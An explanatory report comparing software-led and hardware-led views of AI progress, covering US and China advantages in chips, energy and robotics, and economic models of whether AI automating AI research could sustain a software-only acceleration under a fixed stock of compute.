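# Software or physical infrastructure: what drives AI progress, and what that means for national competitiveness

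## The two pictures and the terms they use

The United States has the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. China makes most of the world's solar panels, installs more factory robots each year than all other countries combined, and has added about ten times as much electrical generating capacity as the United States since 2020. People who expect AI to transform the world mostly accept these facts, but they disagree about which country the facts favour because they disagree about what drives AI progress and what turns it into wealth or power.

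In the software-led picture, AI progress comes mostly from better algorithms and models, running on existing chips or on a stock of chips that grows only modestly. In the hardware-led picture, chips, energy, factories and robots determine how fast AI advances or how fast it affects everything else.

In *America and China*, a November 2026 essay in Freedom Frequency, the China analyst Dan Wang says that American AI developers are six to nine months ahead of their Chinese rivals and that the United States has roughly seven times China's computing capacity. The researcher Samm Sacks, quoted in Chan and Castillo's *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026), calls the American lead in models "narrow and fragile". But Wang also says that China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, while the United States has added roughly 200. (A large nuclear reactor supplies about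 one gigawatt.) According to the International Energy Agency's *Recent trends*, China met 80 percent of world demand for finished solar panels in 2024 and supplied 90 percent of the wafers and polysilicon that go into them.

MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, estimates in *Embodied AI* that China made about 90 percent of the world's humanoid robots in 2025. But that was only 12,800 machines, and their parts come from several countries. According to McKinsey's *China's humanoid robot edge*, China has 90 percent of world capacity for the permanent magnets in robot motors, 40 percent for precision bearings and 30 percent for driver boards and power electronics.

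In August 2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked a guest about a worry that follows from the hardware-led picture. If AI becomes an industrial race to build solar panels, batteries and chips, he asked, "Why does China just not win by default?"

### Three separate questions

That question, like most talk of an AI race, conflates three others: what makes AI systems more capable, what makes an economy produce more, and what gives a state power over other states.

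*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses one formula to describe how algorithms and computing power produce AI capabilities, and another to describe how those capabilities affect the wider economy. The paper also allows for AI that improves "narrowly", getting much better at the tasks of AI research without getting much better at other valuable work. In that case the models would improve dramatically, but little of that progress might show up in economic statistics.

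A country can gain power from AI capability with little contribution from output. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, raise the possibility that a state could turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. A country doesn't need more steel or robots to win in cyberspace, though it would need them in a long war fought with drones and shells.

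Someone can therefore consistently believe that algorithms drive capability while factories and power stations determine output and military strength. Others see hardware as important to capability itself. Freedom Frequency reports that some Chinese researchers believe combining AI models with robots is a better route to general intelligence than concentrating on the models.

Hardware also includes chips, where the United States is ahead, so the term should not be equated with China. Wang used to think that China was better placed in the long run, but he changed his mind over the past year. The first reason he gives is that the American lead in computing capacity, which is a hardware advantage, keeps growing.

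### What goes into an AI model

Most of the AI in this dispute is large language models. A developer first trains a model on enormous amounts of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model predicts the text well. A second stage of training teaches it to solve problems, write code and act as an assistant. Four inputs determine the model's quality: algorithms, compute, data and researchers.

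Algorithms are the methods of training and running a model. The usual measure of them is algorithmic efficiency, or how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. Using a simple version of this measure, Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training compute needed to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Modern systems surpassed GPT-2 long ago, so the figure is better evidence of how much less compute old abilities need than of how developers reach new ones.

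Compute is computing power. Developers use it to train models, to run the experiments that show which new methods work, and to operate finished models, which is called inference. When people say "compute", they most often mean compute for training, as *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) points out, although a shortage of compute for experiments might be what holds research back. People who disagree about whether chips limit AI progress may be thinking of different uses of compute.

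Data used to mean text from the internet and demonstrations by human experts. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress past 2028. In mathematics and coding, a computer can check the answer, so developers get around this shortage by letting models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that succeed. In biology, the check is often a laboratory experiment, which is slower and costs more.

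Researchers are harder to count by country than chips. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that around 37 percent of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations and 32 percent for American ones. AI systems now also do part of the researchers' work, and the software-led picture depends on this fact more than on any other.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) collected growth rates for each input as of March 2025. The compute used in the largest training runs was growing about 4.5-fold a year. Better training algorithms contributed another factor of three each year. Improvements made after the main training, such as teaching models to use tools, contributed perhaps a further factor of three, though that figure is an informal estimate by the AI developer Anthropic. Multiplied together, the three factors give growth of about 40-fold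 a year. Measured in doublings, extra compute supplied roughly two-fifths of that growth and software the rest.

The balance seems to have moved further towards software since then. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in model capabilities (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). He also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments on chips. Crediting a gain to algorithms leaves out the compute used to discover them, which is one reason the same history can support either picture.

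Growth rates like these are easier to compare as doubling times, meaning how long a quantity takes to double. A quantity that triples every year doubles about every seven and a half months, and one that grows 4.5-fold a year doubles about every five and a half.

The other recurring measure in this debate is elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input changes by one percent and the others stay fixed. If the elasticity of algorithmic progress with respect to researchers is 0.5, one percent more researchers bring half a percent more progress, and twice as many bring about 41 percent more, since two to the power 0.5 is about 1.41. An elasticity can change. If a laboratory keeps hiring without buying chips for the new researchers' experiments, each extra researcher will add less.

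An input with a low elasticity can still account for most of the growth if its quantity suddenly increases a great deal, because an input's contribution to growth is roughly its elasticity multiplied by its own growth rate. An AI system that does research is that kind of input, because a developer with enough chips can run a million copies of it.

### Fabs, electricity and actuators

Compute depends on a long physical supply chain. Companies such as Nvidia, in the United States, design AI chips. Manufacturers, above all TSMC in Taiwan, make them in chip factories called fabs. The fabs depend on specialised machines, including the lithography machines that ASML builds in the Netherlands to print the finest patterns onto silicon. The finished chips go into data centres, which need electricity day and night, and therefore power stations and transmission lines.

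Each link has a lead time, the time between deciding to build something and being able to use it. A developer can use a better algorithm almost immediately on chips it already owns, but crews must build and connect a power station before anyone can use it.

Robots have their own supply chain, and its most important part is the actuator, which produces movement as a muscle does. Jamestown Foundation's *New Gains in PRC Robotics Software & Hardware* describes its parts. A motor converts energy into motion, and a reducer works like a gearbox, trading speed for turning force. Many actuators also contain a ball screw, a threaded shaft running through ball bearings, which turns rotation into a precise push or pull. Neither the United States nor China has a complete supply chain for robots at home. Three companies, Schaeffler of Germany and THK and NSK of Japan, supply 90 percent of the special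 ball screws that robots use for precise positioning, according to MERICS, and most leading Chinese robot makers work with Nvidia's chips or software.

### Three feedback loops and their delays

Both pictures allow for AI to speed up its own development, but they differ over where this happens. In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill distinguish three feedback loops, each with a built-in delay before one improvement can contribute to the next.

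In the software loop, AI systems do the research and engineering that people now do at an AI developer. They improve the training algorithms, the data and the ways of using compute at run time, and the resulting better models make further improvements. The main delay is training a new leading model, which takes about three months. Refining an existing model takes much less time.

In the chip technology loop, AI does the research at companies like Nvidia, TSMC and ASML that leads to better chips from the same number of factories, and more powerful chips allow more capable AI. Factories need months to adopt a new technology and then many more months to produce a useful stock of the new chips.

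The chip production loop increases the number of chips. Robots mine the raw materials, transport them, and build and run the fabs. The extra chips train and run more AI, which designs better robots to build still more fabs. The loop has a delay of years because each fab has to be built before it can produce anything. If a fab takes three years to build, a software developer could train a dozen successive models in that time.

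These are typical delays, and some parts of each loop are faster than others. Manufacturers can often start making chips from a new Nvidia design immediately, whereas an improved ASML machine must be built and installed in a fab before it has any effect. The delays could also shrink as AI finds faster ways to train models or build factories.

Forethought expects AI to take over the work in the same order, software first and chip production last. AI developers have direct access to their own workflows and can generate the data they need to automate them. Chip research relies more on knowledge that specialists learn through apprenticeship, and its experiments are physical. Production needs advanced robots, and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI. The forecast is plausible, but fast progress in robotics would change the order.

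A loop with a short delay won't necessarily speed up, since each round may yield less than the one before. These loops also don't cover the whole economy, because all of them end in more or better AI. Robots and factories could also multiply to make houses, cars and solar panels, in a wider industrial feedback loop that includes chip production.

### AI in late 2026, and who holds each picture

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do essentially all the cognitive work that people can do remotely. Definitions vary, and MacAskill and Moorhouse require performance at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Both definitions leave out manual work, so a world with AGI could still be short of machines able to wire a building. The two pictures differ greatly on how much that shortage would matter.

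No public system meets either definition yet, but AI systems are quickly getting closer in work done on a computer. The independent evaluator METR estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. On its largely software-based tests, this was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best public models now reach up to 27 hours, on newer and harder tasks, and that the figure is doubling about every 3.6 months. In company figures collected by Chan and colleagues, AI systems wrote over 80 percent of approved code at Anthropic by May 2026, and the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March to 26 percent in August. Chan and colleagues add that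 OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish.

Physical work is much further behind. MERICS quotes the founder of UBTech, a leading Chinese robot maker, as saying that humanoid robots in Chinese factories are "only half as efficient as humans".

On the software-led side, Chan and colleagues treat acceleration through software alone as the near-term possibility that most needs attention. The group includes the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz goes further in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) and thinks AI may be less than a year from fully taking over its own improvement.

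On the hardware-led side, Beniamino Irdi, in the German Marshall Fund's *The AI Race Enters the Physical World*, expects the contest to move towards machines that act in the physical world, and he sees China ahead in building the foundations for them. Angela Huyue Zhang likewise puts less weight on who has the best model than on which country can embed AI in everyday products and services. Forethought's researchers are harder to place, because they take all three loops seriously and think a software acceleration could stall and leave further progress to industry.

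## How AI research speeds up AI research

In the software feedback loop, a more capable model gets more research done, and that research makes algorithms more efficient. The developer can use the compute this saves to train a still more capable model, even if it has bought no new chips.

Each part of this loop is already operating. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's comparison of its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. Claude models from 2025 did better half of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 percent of the time in April 2026. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. But most technologies help improve themselves to some degree, as computers do when engineers use them to design better ones, and such a loop can exist for decades without speeding up progress.

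### The condition for acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues start from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 general model of innovation. In their version, the rate at which researchers improve algorithmic efficiency depends on how many researchers there are and on the current level of efficiency. Past discoveries can make new ones easier, by providing tools, or harder, by using up the easy ideas. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, economists have found that steady progress takes an ever-growing research effort.

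Suppose A rises by 1 percent while the number of researchers and the stock of compute stay the same. If the flow of new improvements also rises by 1 percent, A keeps growing at the same percentage rate. If the flow rises by more than 1 percent, the growth rate goes up, and the next 1 percent increase in A raises it again. Progress therefore speeds up by itself when the elasticity of new improvements with respect to A is greater than 1.

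AI gives A another way to affect that flow, because higher efficiency makes models more capable and more capable models find more improvements. Effects along a chain multiply, and separate routes add up, so:

total elasticity = direct effect of A + (effect of efficiency on capability × effect of capability on improvements)

The table gives an invented example. In every row, the direct effect is 0.3, a 1 percent gain in efficiency raises capability by 2 percent, and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months. The rows differ only in how useful AI is for research.

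| Case | Extra improvements from 1% more capability | Total elasticity | Months for each of four successive doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fizzling | 0.10% | 0.3 + 2 × 0.10 = 0.5 | 12, 17, 24, 34 |
| Steady | 0.35% | 0.3 + 2 × 0.35 = 1.0 | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| Accelerating | 0.60% | 0.3 + 2 × 0.60 = 1.5 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 |

Efficiency still rises in the fizzling case, but more and more slowly. In the accelerating case, the doubling time shrinks so quickly that the formula gives infinitely many doublings in about 41 months. No real system could do that, so the elasticity must eventually fall.

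Machines that can design better machines would not necessarily cause an intelligence explosion, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that there would "unquestionably" be one. Even if AI did all the research, progress could slow down if ideas became harder to find faster than AI got better at finding them. Progress could also start to accelerate while people still do part of the work.

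### Putting numbers to the condition

To test the condition, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite it in terms of three quantities that are measurable in principle. The product of the three has to exceed 1.

The return to research is the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have staff numbers and experimental compute at the leading developers. Each doubling of effort has therefore produced about one doubling of efficiency, so the return is about 1.

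Another is the effect of efficiency on capability. The paper measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI builds from many benchmark results. Across models, multiplying training compute by about 2.7 (the constant e) goes with about 6.5 more points on the index. The paper treats an efficiency gain as equivalent to the same increase in compute.

There is almost no direct evidence of how much each extra point raises research effort, so the paper calculates how large the effect would have to be. A 2.7-fold gain in efficiency yields 6.5 points. To produce the next gain of the same size, those points must together raise research effort 2.7-fold, so each must contribute 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15 percent more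 productive.

The paper compares this threshold with a rough estimate of the actual figure. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers. By April 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold speed-up from Claude. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. An average of 15 percent per point would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

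The paper calls the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey and found the results to be weak evidence because of the sample size, the framing and the difficulty of judging such things. A speed-up in engineering also overstates the gain in research effort, since research needs compute as well as labour. Both problems suggest a true average below 9 percent. But the gains have grown over time. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and the latest points are probably worth more than those of early 2025. The paper concludes that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but might become so in the near future.

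### How fast algorithms improve

The 15 percent threshold is no more certain than the 9 percent estimate, because it depends on how fast algorithms have been improving. Researchers can't observe that directly, so they usually compare models' capabilities with the compute that went into them and attribute to algorithms any improvement that compute doesn't explain.

The estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect differ widely. For pretraining, the first stage of training, one estimate is a threefold gain a year, while another is 1.5-fold for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. For the whole development process, one estimate is 3.5-fold a year and another, from Anson Ho of Epoch AI in February 2026, is tenfold.

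The choice of estimate for efficiency growth can reverse the conclusion. If efficiency has grown tenfold a year while research effort has grown threefold, the return to research is about 2.1 instead of 1. The threshold then falls from 15 percent per point to about 7 percent, and the 9 percent estimate exceeds it. If efficiency has grown 2.5-fold a year, the threshold rises to about 18 percent. It would also rise if AI labour has expanded research effort as quickly as OpenAI's 100-fold figure suggests, because the same algorithmic gains would then have required more effort. The paper leaves AI labour out of the growth in effort because developers don't publish the share of their research spending that goes to it.

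Jared Kaplan's December 2026 statement gives a reason to think that outside estimates of algorithmic progress are too low. He writes that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. Anyone who overestimates compute will attribute too little of the progress to algorithms. This fits Kaplan's claim that algorithms have recently contributed more to progress than compute has.

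Past algorithmic gains may still be a poor guide to progress on a fixed stock of chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites a study that retrained older designs with and without individual innovations. The study accounted for a nearly 7,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023, but changes that help equally at every scale contributed only a factor of about 2.6. The rest depended on training runs getting bigger.

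### Narrow acceleration and growth spurts

Cunningham and colleagues call capabilities narrow if they help improve algorithms and broad if they contribute to economic output. Only narrow capabilities feed back into AI research, so faster progress in algorithms might not spread far beyond it.

For broad capabilities to accelerate too, algorithmic gains must keep carrying over into them. Suppose the loop's total elasticity is 1.2, so algorithms are accelerating, but each 1 percent gain in efficiency weakens the carry-over by 0.3 percent. Broad capabilities accelerate only if the first number minus the second is above 1. Here the result is 0.9, so broad capabilities improve ever more slowly even as algorithms improve ever faster.

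The paper considers a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term, and expects it mostly in work that a computer can check, such as software, games and mathematics. The line between narrow and broad acceleration is blurred, since much checkable work is valuable. A narrow system might also discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would quickly make them better at everything else.

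Even within AI research, the acceleration may be temporary. AI will help with some parts of training more than others, and the parts it can't improve will come to account for most of the compute. For example, a training run might use half its compute on a process AI can improve and half on one it can't. If AI makes the first process ten times as efficient, the run needs 55 percent of the original compute. A thousandfold improvement would still leave it needing slightly more than 50 percent, so total efficiency can't double until AI also improves the second process.

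Some processes are also close to a natural limit. If a kernel, the low-level program that runs calculations on a chip, is already 50 percent efficient, its speed can at most double. The paper predicts that AI will help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with new model architectures, which are expensive to test. The easiest gains would then come early, so a fast start would be weak evidence that the acceleration will last.

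### Cheaper AI labour and more capable AI

Most models of how AI speeds up AI research assume that researchers are interchangeable, so that enough weak researchers can match a strong one. Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI rejects this assumption in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. His counterexample is Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If the assumption were true, some number of first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Radford.

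Tadepalli instead separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of research that each unit of compute yields on those tasks. The compute here is for running AI researchers, not for training models. He finds that acceleration can sustain itself only if both capability and efficiency improve fast enough.

If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do become a bottleneck. Its severity depends on the elasticity of substitution (sigma), which measures how easily one input replaces another. When sigma is below 1, the scarcer input limits output. At the value Tadepalli uses, 0.61, a laboratory whose AI can do half of the research tasks can produce at most about six times as much as its human researchers alone, however much AI labour it has. If AI can do 90 percent of the tasks, the limit is about 370 times.

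If only capability improves, AI can do more tasks but the number of automated researchers doesn't grow, so the developer has to spread the same AI labour more thinly.

Tadepalli measures capability by METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. He estimates from the lengths of 96 METR tasks that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the research work people still do. He attributes 46 percent of the growth in horizons to software and the rest to compute. The resulting return is 3.45, well above the 1 required for acceleration.

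Tadepalli's calculation assumes that the horizon doubles every 131 days, which is the rate since 2023 according to an update METR (2026) published in January. With the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues now report, the capability return would be about 4.1. They also report that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. These results matter less to Tadepalli's conclusion than they might seem to, because the efficiency return is weaker than the capability return.

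Tadepalli's pooled estimate is that efficiency has improved about 2.5-fold a year. Research staff have grown about 2.4-fold, giving a return of 1.07, just enough for progress to accelerate. He ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the range of published estimates, and progress accelerated in 49 percent of the runs. He warns against reading this as a probability, since the runs reflect how much the estimates disagree. Efficiency was the weaker side in 80 percent of the runs. Progress accelerated in none of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency growth, compared with 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

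The model leaves out compute for experiments, which makes acceleration look easier. It also treats AI that surpasses the best human researchers at a task as merely more efficient, which could make acceleration look harder.

### Signs of acceleration in 2026

The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

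The main calculation uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the result as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80 percent of the current speed-up. Outsiders can't check that share, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

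Progress can also speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, well before coding agents were doing much research. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models on three measures, but it saw no acceleration on a fourth.

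In 2025, Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* argued that benchmark scores overstate progress because developers treat benchmarks as training goals, and that AI research is too messy and dependent on data for AI to cause runaway progress. It predicted much progress but no "obvious acceleration". METR's findings count against that prediction, at least for well-specified tasks. They are less informative about messier work, the essay's main concern.

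If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Part of that progress comes from training compute, which hasn't sped up to match, so algorithms must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the gain in algorithms, or four to nine times. Faster research also uses up easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra, who works at METR but not on the assessment, estimates that researchers have sped up roughly tenfold, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic staff informally report about twelvefold.

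Other estimates are lower. A July note from METR (2026) starts from Anthropic's report that its engineers were producing eight times as much code as before. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, a standard economic formula gives a 2.8-fold speed-up overall. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good as the old and that AI helps only with coding.

Even a twelvefold speed-up wouldn't show that the loop has passed the threshold in Cunningham and colleagues. A twelvefold gain over 16 index points would be just enough if labour were the only input to research. If labour counts for half, as in Cotra's calculation, research effort has risen only about 3.5-fold, or 8 percent per point. The staff are using internal models that presumably score higher than Opus 4.8, which would spread the gain over more points and make it smaller per point. Like the 9 percent estimate, though,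 this is an average, and the most recent points could have added considerably more.

### How large an acceleration could be

Researchers who have followed the question closely disagree about whether software alone could sustain an acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, put the probability that it could at roughly 50 percent, well before METR's assessment. He thinks this depends on whether doubling the supply of AI labour would more than double the rate of algorithmic progress. The pace in 2026 has since surprised him. According to Mowshowitz, he had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

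Once AI does all the research, software progress will accelerate only if the return to software research exceeds 1. Forethought researchers Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson put the return between 1 and 4. Davidson and Tom Houlden later used a central estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. At the low end of that range, progress would slow down.

Davidson and Houlden also estimated how far an acceleration would go before it ran into diminishing returns and the limits of what software can do. They gave it about a 60 percent chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance of compressing more than ten. Those years are measured at the recent pace of progress, which came from both compute and software, so three years' worth would be a large gain from software alone.

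## Whether a fixed stock of chips stops the acceleration

A software acceleration has to run on chips that developers already have, and AI research uses many of them. To find out whether a new training method works, researchers have to train a model with it and measure the result. They can run many of these tests on small models, but methods that work in small models sometimes fail in large ones, so some tests have to be close to full size. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs took the other 10 percent.

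If AI multiplies the number of researchers but not the number of chips, there will be more ideas than there is compute to test them. The AIs doing the research also run on chips, so with a fixed stock, each one added leaves less compute for experiments. People disagree about how much this would slow progress.

### How well researchers can replace chips

Economists often describe this kind of problem with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. It combines compute and labour into a single quantity of research input:

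research input = [w × compute^r + (1 − w) × labour^r]^(1/r), where r = (sigma − 1)/sigma

The weight on compute, w, lies between 0 and 1. When sigma is exactly 1, the formula becomes compute^w × labour^(1 − w).

Suppose the weights are equal, compute stays at 1 and labour rises from 1 to 100. If sigma is 0.7, r is about −0.43, and 100 to that power is 0.139. The average of 1 and 0.139 is 0.569, and raising this to the power 1/r gives 3.7, so a hundred times the labour brings only 3.7 times the research input. Adding still more labour shrinks the 0.139 towards zero, but the compute term stays at 1, so research input never rises above about 5.

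The table repeats the calculation for other values.

| Sigma | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 10,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6 | 15 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | none |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | 3,200 | none |

The ceiling also depends on the weights. At a sigma of 0.7, it falls to 2.6 if compute has a weight of two-thirds and rises to 13 if that weight is one-third.

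The non-zero values of sigma give similar results for a tenfold increase in labour, which is roughly where Anthropic seems to be. Its staff informally report a twelvefold speed-up, which would multiply research input by 2.5 if sigma is 0.7 and by 3.5 if sigma is 1. Cotra's estimate that algorithms are improving two to three times as fast as before is too rough to distinguish between these two values. But it makes a sigma of zero hard to believe, unless growth in experimental compute explains the gain.

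### Estimates from four AI developers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated sigma from the choices of four developers: OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. They used 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year.

The method relies on prices. If wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company trying to keep its costs down will use more compute per researcher. The easier it is to replace researchers with compute, the bigger the shift. A sigma of 2 means that a 1 percent rise in relative wages leads to 2 percent more compute per researcher.

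The baseline calculation gives a sigma of 2.58, so compute and researchers replace each other easily. The other version counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute, by dividing a company's research compute by the compute it used to train that year's models. This gives a sigma of −0.10. A negative sigma has no meaning in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

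The two versions disagree because, relative to wages, the price of compute fell sharply while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. In both versions, wages made up a shrinking share of research costs. If a company spends a growing share of its budget on compute while compute is getting cheaper, it is probably using compute in place of labor. But frontier models grew so quickly that near-frontier experiments became more expensive even as compute got cheaper, and a company that still spends a growing share of its budget on them probably can't use labor instead.

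Whitfill and Wu then ask under what condition algorithms would improve explosively on fixed compute once AI could fully replace human researchers. The condition depends on phi, the direct effect of existing algorithms on the flow of new improvements, and on lambda, the percentage by which that flow rises when research input rises by 1 percent. The last column of the table uses invented values of 0.3 for phi, 0.8 for lambda and 0.5 for the weight on compute.

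| Sigma | Condition for an explosion | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | phi + lambda > 1 | 1.1, so progress explodes |
| Exactly 1 | phi + (1 − w) × lambda > 1 | 0.7, so it fizzles |
| Below 1 | phi > 1 | 0.3, so it fizzles |

When sigma is below 1, research input can't grow past a ceiling. Progress can then keep accelerating only if each discovery makes the next ones so much easier that research input doesn't need to grow. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, because it would mean a constant number of human researchers could cause an explosion.

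Neither estimate of sigma is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed that every company in every year used one-third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio that a news outlet had reported for OpenAI in 2024. A different constant ratio would not affect sigma, but if the ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong. The second could be badly wrong, because a constant ratio implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. The headcounts also include staff who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites.

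Whitfill and Wu report that their results held up when they varied the data and methods, and the estimates for near-frontier experiments did stay close to zero or below it. But a different way of pricing compute lowered the baseline estimate from 2.58 to 0.89. Any value below 1 implies a ceiling, though 0.89 is only about one standard error below 1.

One result seems to count against the baseline. If raw compute were the right measure, adjusting for the size of frontier models should not have changed sigma, but it eliminated the whole effect. The test is weaker than it looks because Whitfill and Wu calculated research compute from training compute, which puts the same numbers on both sides of the second equation. Both later worked on the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls the pair's earlier findings inconclusive.

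### The comparison with manufacturing

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett cite an estimate of 0.7 for sigma between labour and capital in American manufacturing. They argue that a similar value in AI research would stop a software acceleration before efficiency had improved even tenfold.

Erdil and Barnett also note that, of the software fields they compared, AI has had the fastest growth in experimental compute and the fastest software progress, both three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that compute helps but, as they acknowledge, doesn't show whether labour could replace it. They also argue that programming tools had already automated much of research without dramatically speeding it up. METR's finding that the pace of Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled weakens that argument, although a doubling is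 still well below the fivefold ceiling implied by a sigma of 0.7. Erdil and Barnett admit that their evidence is poor and can't rule out a sigma of 1 or more, but they conclude that a software-only acceleration is unlikely by default.

Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he described as a rough note. He thinks estimates from manufacturing are only weak evidence about AI research. They often come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by only about a factor of two, whereas a software acceleration could multiply research labour by many thousands. With equal weights, doubling labour raises output by 38 percent if sigma is 0.7 and by 41 percent if it is 1. That small difference is easy to mismeasure, but it determines whether output has a ceiling when the stock of chips is fixed.

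Factory data also measure the effect of adding workers, while a software acceleration would produce smarter and faster ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best. Eight guesses aren't much evidence, but adding workers does differ from improving them, and the manufacturing figure doesn't account for that.

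Estimates of sigma also tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because companies eventually redesign their production to suit the inputs they have. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks, while a manufacturer might need decades. This argument is less convincing for work that depends on experiments. Ho and Whitfill point out in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that even infinitely many brilliant researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish, and that some discoveries have to come after others.

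Davidson gives more weight to whether the implied ceilings are plausible. Estimates of the elasticity of substitution from the wider economy run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which with equal weights implies that unlimited research labour could speed up AI progress by at most 2 to 100 times. He finds a limit below 10 implausible and has doubts about anything below 30. Trillions of superhuman researchers could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and optimise every part of the software, whereas a washing-machine factory has few comparable opportunities. These limits are his own judgement, informed by conversations with AI researchers, and he accepts that a sceptic could believe in a low ceiling.

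Davidson thinks the most important point is that developers may have several routes to much better AI and need only one to work. Some routes, such as building better software around existing models or using models to generate training data for their successors, might not depend on compute-intensive experiments. A fixed stock of chips would then stop an acceleration only if it held back every route. Davidson offers these routes as possibilities and doesn't show that any would take AI far enough.

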